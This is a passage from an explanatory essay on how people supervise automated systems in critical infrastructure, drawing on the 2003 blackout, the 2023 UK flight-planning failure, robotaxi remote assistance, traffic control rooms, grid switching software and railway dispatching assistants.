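For almost an hour and a half, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Other companies telephoned to report problems on FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators discounted the calls because no alarm matched them. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

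The organisation that was supposed to watch the wider area had lost its view at the same time, for an unrelated reason. Its main tool for estimating the state of the grid had been giving wrong results, so an analyst switched off the automatic runs while fixing it and forgot to switch them back on.

The operators had an hour between the first line failure and the start of the cascade, far longer than any of the drivers described above had. The task force concluded that they could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06. That would have meant deliberately blacking out many customers, and the operators had no reason to consider it while their screens looked normal. When one of them realised what had happened, 24 minutes were left before the cascade began.

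The task force blamed organisations for most of this. FirstEnergy had not understood the weaknesses of its own network, had not kept trees away from its lines, and had no procedure for checking that its monitoring tools worked. Bainbridge had written twenty years earlier that somebody must notice when the alarms fail. A simple precaution is to have the alarm program send a signal every few seconds while it runs, with a separate warning that goes off if the signal stops. A robotaxi centre needs the same precaution, because an empty queue of requests can mean that no car needs help or that requests have stopped arriving.

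### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that NATS uses to process flight plans stopped working. It had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two waypoints with the same three-letter code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. The software confused the two, could not extract the part of the route that crossed the UK, and shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan and also shut down, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

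Unlike the operators in Ohio, the engineers knew at once that something had failed, but they couldn't see why because the evidence pointing to one flight plan was buried in low-level logs. Controllers still had working radar and radios, and data already in the system covered roughly the next four hours. Staff used that time to start entering plans by hand, and NATS cut the number of flights because manual entry is far slower.

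The independent review commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority found in 2024 that much of the delay came from the time staff took to get expert help. The on-call engineer with the necessary expertise was at home on a public holiday, could not fix the system remotely and reached the site more than three hours after the failure. Staff did not call the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer then identified the problem, and the system was running again about six hours after the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

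No aircraft came dangerously close to another. The software stopped safely, and supervisors had the time and authority to reduce traffic to what they could handle. Unlike stopped robotaxis, which block the road, flights that NATS delays are still at their gates.

The backup failed because it was a copy of the main program. A copy protects against a broken computer but not against an input that the program cannot handle. A backup with a different algorithm or data source, as Pham and colleagues recommend, would have had a better chance of working. Human reviewers can have the same weakness. The second person suggested above for school-bus questions would add little if both reviewers saw the same poor image.

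### The moral crumple zone

After failures like these, the person nearest the machine is the easiest to hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this person often takes the blame for the behaviour of a system they had only limited control over. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and the operator likewise absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes over the confusing information they had received.

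Elish claims that the blame falls on the nearest person and that this person had little control. The Uber case fits the first claim closely. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case fits the second claim less well, since she had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, but was watching a television show. She was at fault, but she still carried more than her share of the consequences, because Uber had decided to remove her colleague, disable the emergency braking and withhold the alert, and none of those decisions led to a criminal charge.

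Tesla's drivers had similar control, but blame has been divided more evenly between them and the company. NHTSA pursued Tesla. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a driver who had been reaching for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames human error for the Austin case in its headline, although the NTSB has not determined a cause. The assistant's answer was an error, but the headline leaves out the question that asked two things at once, the unknown quality of the picture, and the software's acceptance of a reply that contradicted its own decision to stop. The official consequences have all fallen on Waymo. No authority has named the assistant, and the recall query concerns the vehicles.

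The two network failures count against Elish's prediction. The 2003 task force described the operators' mistakes in detail but mainly criticised FirstEnergy and the bodies that should have supported it. After the British failure, early press reports blamed a French airline for filing a faulty flight plan. The plan was valid, and the review focused on the software and how NATS organised its engineering support.

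Individuals were blamed most where somebody had died and one identifiable person had been at the controls, and least where several people shared the work and an official body was responsible for preventing a repetition. Five cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it gives remote assistants some reason for concern. They answer questions alone, and a log records their name beside each answer. If an answer leads to a death, the log will make the assistant easy to identify, while the decisions about staffing, image quality and question wording will be spread through years of company records.

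### Successful rescues that nobody investigates

Investigators start from an accident or a violation, so they mostly see cases in which the supervisor failed. They don't open a case when a driver brakes for an obstacle that Autopilot has missed, or when a remote assistant tells a robotaxi to keep waiting for a school bus.

Suppose assistants answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a year and wrongly send ten cars past a bus. An investigator would receive only those ten cases, which don't show whether the assistants prevent more violations than they cause. If they also stop 300 cars whose software would otherwise have driven on, they prevent 30 violations for each one they cause. If the software would have waited every time, they prevent none and only do harm.

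The way cases come to light also distorts the picture. Bus cameras make Austin look worse than cities without them. Crashes into parked fire engines attract more attention than drifting out of a lane, and NHTSA began with those crashes. Investigators also know the outcome. To judge the FirstEnergy operators fairly, they would need to know how often telephone calls like the ones the operators received had turned out to be unimportant, even though the timeline makes it obvious that the operators should have believed these calls.

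These limits affect some conclusions much more than others. A single investigation can prove that a mechanism exists, for instance that a backup can fail on the same input as the system it protects, or that a person can overrule a machine that was right. Regulators can't use it to determine whether one assistant for every 40 cars is enough, or whether assistants prevent more violations than they cause.

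Aviation has reduced the problem by collecting reports of events that ended well. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, in return for some protection from penalties. Robotaxi companies could go further because their software logs every question, every answer and what the car was planning to do, so they wouldn't have to rely on anyone's memory. For each answer that changed the plan, a reviewer could watch the next minute of video and record whether the assistant had prevented a mistake or made one.

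## Observation and interviews in control rooms

Researchers in control rooms can observe the ordinary shifts that accident investigations don't cover. They can record what operators look at, whom they phone and which tools they ignore, and can interview them about what they think of those tools. Such studies usually cover one site or a few people and seldom check whether each decision was right, so they provide evidence of what operators do and think but can't supply error rates.

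### How a traffic centre handles an incident

According to PIARC, the World Road Association, duty operators in a traffic centre watch traffic and weather, judge how serious an incident is, choose a response and contact other agencies, all with little time. In an older survey for CEDR, an association of European road authorities, 15 traffic control centres said their main concern was keeping traffic moving, mostly in irregular situations. They relied most on informing drivers and managing incidents. An operator's workload in a given hour therefore depends largely on the problems that arise.

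Starke, Baber and colleagues (2017), in *Workflows and individual differences during visually guided routine tasks*, observed this work at a centre in Grenoble, France, that manages major roads. Five of its six operators wore eye trackers. One dealt with a broken-down lorry, which took 15 minutes, and another with a broken-down motorbike, which took six. The other three handled a simulated report of an object in the road. The researchers also talked to operators and managers, and divided the work into seven steps:

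1. Receive the report and check that the source is credible.
2. Decide what type of incident it is.
3. Find its location.
4. Judge its effect on traffic.
5. Start a response.
6. Check that drivers are complying.
7. Close the incident log.

Only the fifth step changes anything on the road. The operator can put a message on the overhead signs, restrict access at junctions or send help. The messages come from a fixed set, and the relevant agencies must approve any new wording, so an operator would probably need permission to warn drivers about a street full of stopped robotaxis.

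The operators divided their attention very differently, so the number of screens in a control room is a poor guide to what its staff see. One operator spent 24% of the time looking at a map of the road network, while the others spent at most 7%. All of them used the incident log, whose menus guide the operator through the work. None spent much time on a wall display of 16 fixed camera views, although one operator found the motorbike there.

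Starke and colleagues also cite a 1989 study in which operators dealing with one fault focused on a single source of information and neglected other incidents. That habit would matter most in a blackout, when dozens of junctions fail together. The Grenoble study can't show whether its operators had the same habit, because each handled only one incident. Starke and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

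Observation also can't show how hard a future job will be. In *Development of Future Scenarios*, Zeilstra, Wilms and colleagues describe a technique for predicting operators' mental workload. They used it in Amsterdam's traffic control room to plan for new tunnels. A city could make a similar estimate before asking its traffic centre to deal with stopped driverless cars as well.

### Overriding adaptive signals

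City traffic centres also supervise adaptive signals, and the three best-known systems differ in how easily a person can follow them. SCOOT, developed in Britain, estimates queues from detectors in the road and adjusts signal timings a few seconds at a time. SCATS, developed in Sydney, adjusts timings using data from detectors at the stop lines. Engineers set the limits for the software in both systems, and an operator can put a junction on a fixed plan or hold a green light to clear a route. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, uses a separate software agent at each junction to plan the green lights there and send neighbouring junctions a forecast of incoming traffic.

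An engineer can usually trace a longer green light in SCOOT to an estimated queue and a small permitted change. In Surtrac the cause may be traffic that a neighbouring junction has forecast, and the engineer then needs the records of both junctions, as in the earlier example of two junctions that jam each other.

Neither the Grenoble study nor the CEDR survey measured how often staff can explain a timing change. A researcher could pick 20 changes from the past hour, ask the operator on duty to explain each one, and compare the answers with the software's log.

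Counting overrides would be easier than observing and interviewing operators, but much less informative. An operator may override the signals because the software is performing badly, or because a march is about to cross a road where the detectors show nothing unusual. A low count may mean that the software works well or that nobody is monitoring it. A useful record of each override would include the operator's reason and what happened to the traffic queues afterwards.

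### Alarm load from incident detection

In Grenoble, operators could receive reports by phone, by radio or from software that detects incidents in camera images. Newer AI tools do the same job as this software. Vendors often advertise the share of incidents their tools detect, but the number of false alarms matters just as much to operators.

Suppose a centre has 300 cameras that each produce one false alarm a day, and the software also detects all 15 of the day's real incidents. Operators get 315 alarms a day, or one about every four and a half minutes, and fewer than 5% are real. Guidance for process plants treats about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable in normal operation. If each false alarm takes a minute to check, operators spend a total of five hours a day checking them, and they learn that an alarm is usually false.

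If each camera gave one false alarm every ten days, a third of the alarms would be real. The daily average can still be misleading, because heavy rain or low sun may cause false alarms on many cameras at once. An independent evaluation should therefore report false alarms per operator in the worst hour as well as the share of incidents detected.

### Choosing among switching actions on a power grid

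Grid operators do more of their work in advance. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) compare this work with running railways and airspace in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a perspective article in *iScience*. They drew on a workshop with representatives of two grid operators (RTE and TenneT), two railway companies (Deutsche Bahn and Swiss Federal Railways) and Portugal's air traffic control provider. Several of the researchers work for these organisations, and the article reports no experiment.

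According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers have few automated assistants. When a line might overload, they use their experience to come up with a remedy, then test it in a simulation. They can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or change the switches in a substation so that power takes another path, which costs almost nothing. The remedy has to leave the grid *N-1 secure*, meaning the grid would stay within its limits if any single line, generator or other element failed.

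*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) presents software that proposes such switching actions. Two of the researchers work for Elia Group, which owns grid operators in Belgium and Germany, and planners at two European operators are testing the software. One test grid had about 10 billion billion combinations of up to three substation changes and two line disconnections. The software tries tens of thousands of combinations a second on a simplified model of the grid, then checks the most promising ones on a full model.

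Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes for this task, and those in Belgium aim to finish within 30. The software therefore has to deliver its proposals within 15 minutes, including seven minutes to load the grid data. Planners use the remaining time for checks the software leaves out.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Would any line overload if one element failed? | The software |
| Would short-circuit currents stay within safe limits? | The planner, with a further study if needed |
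| Would the grid remain stable in the seconds after a fault? | The planner, with a further study if needed |
| Does the action still help at other times of day? | The planner, unless the software also runs for those times |
| Is the new layout too far from the normal one? | The software counts the changes and the planner judges the risk |

The last question matters because these actions open connections, leaving fewer alternative paths for power if something else fails. The software offers proposals with different numbers of changes so that the planner can compare a layout that changes little with one that changes more. In one test, 133 proposals passed the full check. Reviewing them all in 15 minutes would leave less than seven seconds for each, so a person can only supervise this software if it reduces the list to a few.

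Mussi and colleagues define the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time the action takes. If a power line will overheat at 2 pm and the remedy takes 20 minutes, the last time to decide is 1:40 pm. Software that starts at 1:20 and runs for 15 minutes leaves the operator five minutes to check its answer. A grid company could require its software to deliver every proposal a fixed time before the last time to decide.

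In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission grid operator. The tool gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software. Their reasoning is plausible, because an operator has to compare the options to choose one, but the paper includes no measurements of how operators' choices changed.

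### Re-ordering trains

A railway dispatcher may have only minutes to judge a proposal from dispatching software. In *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, Zieger and Richta (2025) describe an assistant that their employer, the German rail network operator, is piloting in six areas with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. It relies mainly on mathematical optimisation, with some machine learning to speed up the search. Each search takes up to a minute, and the software uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible plan.

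Suppose a fast train is running three minutes late behind a slower one, and the software suggests an overtake at the next station. The dispatcher reads the suggestion in a separate window, finds the two trains on the main display and decides whether the overtake makes sense. If it does, the dispatcher phones the local *signal setter*, who controls the station's signals and carries out the overtake.

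Before accepting the software's suggestion, the dispatcher has to consider whether the slower train's crew or carriages are needed elsewhere soon, because the software doesn't check this. An overtake that saves three minutes here could delay a later departure. The trains have also moved since the calculation began. The software includes a correction for this, but the dispatcher must still check that there is enough time to act.

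Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers leave suggestions unused, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts, which are the periods the company built the assistant for. If reading, checking and phoning take two minutes per suggestion, a dispatcher can handle at most 30 an hour, however quickly the software produces them.

The company plans to build the assistant into a new control system. The dispatcher will accept a suggestion on the main display, the signal setter will accept or reject it on a second display, and they will phone each other only if they disagree. This should save time, but phone calls also let the signal setter mention that a platform is crowded or a set of points has been slow all morning. A signal setter with a queue of suggestions to click through may be less likely to mention such problems.

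Railways are nevertheless a fairly safe place to learn how people use such tools. Mussi and colleagues note that the signalling system works independently of rescheduling decisions, so a bad decision causes delay rather than a collision. Zieger and Richta don't report what share of suggestions dispatchers accept. Dispatchers can rate each suggestion with a thumbs up or down, but they probably rate the fewest when they are busiest, so the ratings may miss the periods that matter most.

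### The case that assistance lowers workload

Supporters of these tools argue that they let a person consider more options with less effort. The switching software's search speed supports the claim about more options, since nobody could test thousands of layouts by hand in 45 minutes. Zieger and Richta say their assistant has received much positive feedback and some criticism, and is already having an effect in daily use. But they work for the company that runs it, and they publish no comparison of delays or workload with and without the assistant.

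The strongest evidence that such software lowers workload still comes from Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic simulations, in which the benefit depended on the software being reliable.

Mussi and colleagues want AI to reduce the number of screens and tools that operators monitor, but they warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring. The German dispatching assistant added a window at first because the company could not yet build the assistant into the main display. Workload may rise during a pilot even if the finished tool would lower it, so a company that judged the tool by the pilot alone could reject it too early.

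AI4REALNET, the European research project behind the *iScience* article, should eventually provide better evidence. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but no results from operators. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator (Bessa, 2026), describes a plan to bring the software components together at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026.

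The studies considered here also provide no evidence from working control rooms about assistants based on language models. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) finds it difficult to judge whether these assistants are ready for operational use, because researchers have documented few results in enough detail. The largest grids in published tests had about 100 to 200 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, while a large transmission operator has around 10,000. The paper also tests its own assistant on grids of up to 100,000 buses, but for studying requests to connect to the grid, which leave far more time for checking than an overloaded line does.

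### Skill loss and local knowledge

To avoid the loss of attention and skill that Bainbridge described, Mussi and colleagues propose making the operator a *director*, who sets goals for software agents and instructs them as they work. An operator might tell the software to reduce the load in one region by 20% and then examine its plan for doing so. This keeps the operator involved, but it gives them more practice in setting goals than in finding a safe switching action by hand.

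The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point about lost practice to AI in general. It has no data from control rooms, and its strongest examples are about lawyers and radiologists.

The same software could also help people learn. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, say that experienced grid operators face a growing workload and have little time to train newcomers. They suggest that an AI assistant could guide trainees through simulation tools and propose alternatives. A trainee might explore more congested grids in a week than would occur in months of real shifts. Whether this builds judgement depends on whether the trainee has to predict the result before the software shows it.

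A company could hide the software's suggestions for one shift a month and compare the operators' own choices with the software's. If the choices differed increasingly over a year, the operators might be losing skill or the software might be improving. Experienced reviewers would have to compare the choices to tell which.

Some of what experienced staff know is never recorded in a database. In Grenoble, operators recalled similar past incidents mainly by talking to colleagues. German signal setters may question a dispatcher's decision because they know their stretch of line better than the dispatcher does. Such knowledge lets people notice trouble early, such as a queue at a familiar exit that is longer than usual for a Tuesday. Software trained on incident logs can learn only from what somebody entered, and the Grenoble log started only after an operator had decided that the incident needed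 a response.

Logs also leave out local habits. Some Grenoble incidents stayed open because they were taking longer than expected, others because they were scheduled roadworks. An operator knows which is which, but an analyst would have to ask before using the logs to measure how quickly the centre cleared incidents or to train software to predict it.

### Who sees a combined failure

Boundaries between control areas cause problems even within one railway. Zieger and Richta describe a case where the software in one area schedules one train to overtake another. The neighbouring area's software doesn't receive this change, so it plans for the old order and makes an oncoming train wait much longer than necessary. Sharing results between the areas shortens the wait, but the two areas calculate at different moments and may need several rounds to reach a consistent plan.

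Responsibility for roads is also divided among control rooms. Austroads' *Overview of TMCs*, training material from the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, notes that toll roads and major tunnels often have their own control rooms, which must exchange information with the city's main traffic centre. Some large centres have public transport staff in the room full time, so they can settle a conflict between buses and signals without a phone call. On power grids, according to Mussi and colleagues, rules set in advance which operator leads when several must act together.

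These arrangements connect people within transport or within electricity. A power cut that also damages the mobile network involves at least four control rooms, each with different information about the incident.

| Control room | What it can see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | Which parts of the network have lost supply | Which junctions are blocked |
| City traffic centre | Which signals have stopped sending data | Whether the power or the data link has failed |
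| Mobile network operator | Which masts are running on batteries | Which vehicles depend on them |
| Robotaxi company | Which of its cars need help | When power will return, and where rival cars are stuck |

AI4REALNET is building a display that can serve power grids, railways and air traffic. Each sector can use the same software for its own network, but the display doesn't show one person all three networks.

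A city's emergency managers come closest to seeing the whole event because they can call all four organisations. But they have to get through to each one, and they struggled to reach Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. They also depend on what each organisation reports.

The control rooms would need to share only some of their information. If the batteries at a group of traffic signals last four hours and a crew needs one hour to bring a generator, the traffic centre has three hours after the power fails to decide whether to send one. To decide well, it needs the power company's latest estimate of when supply will return. If the mobile masts there have only two hours of battery power, the robotaxi company has to withdraw its cars within those two hours, while it can still reach them. Each deadline depends on information from another control room, so someone has to be responsible for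 collecting the estimates and passing them on.
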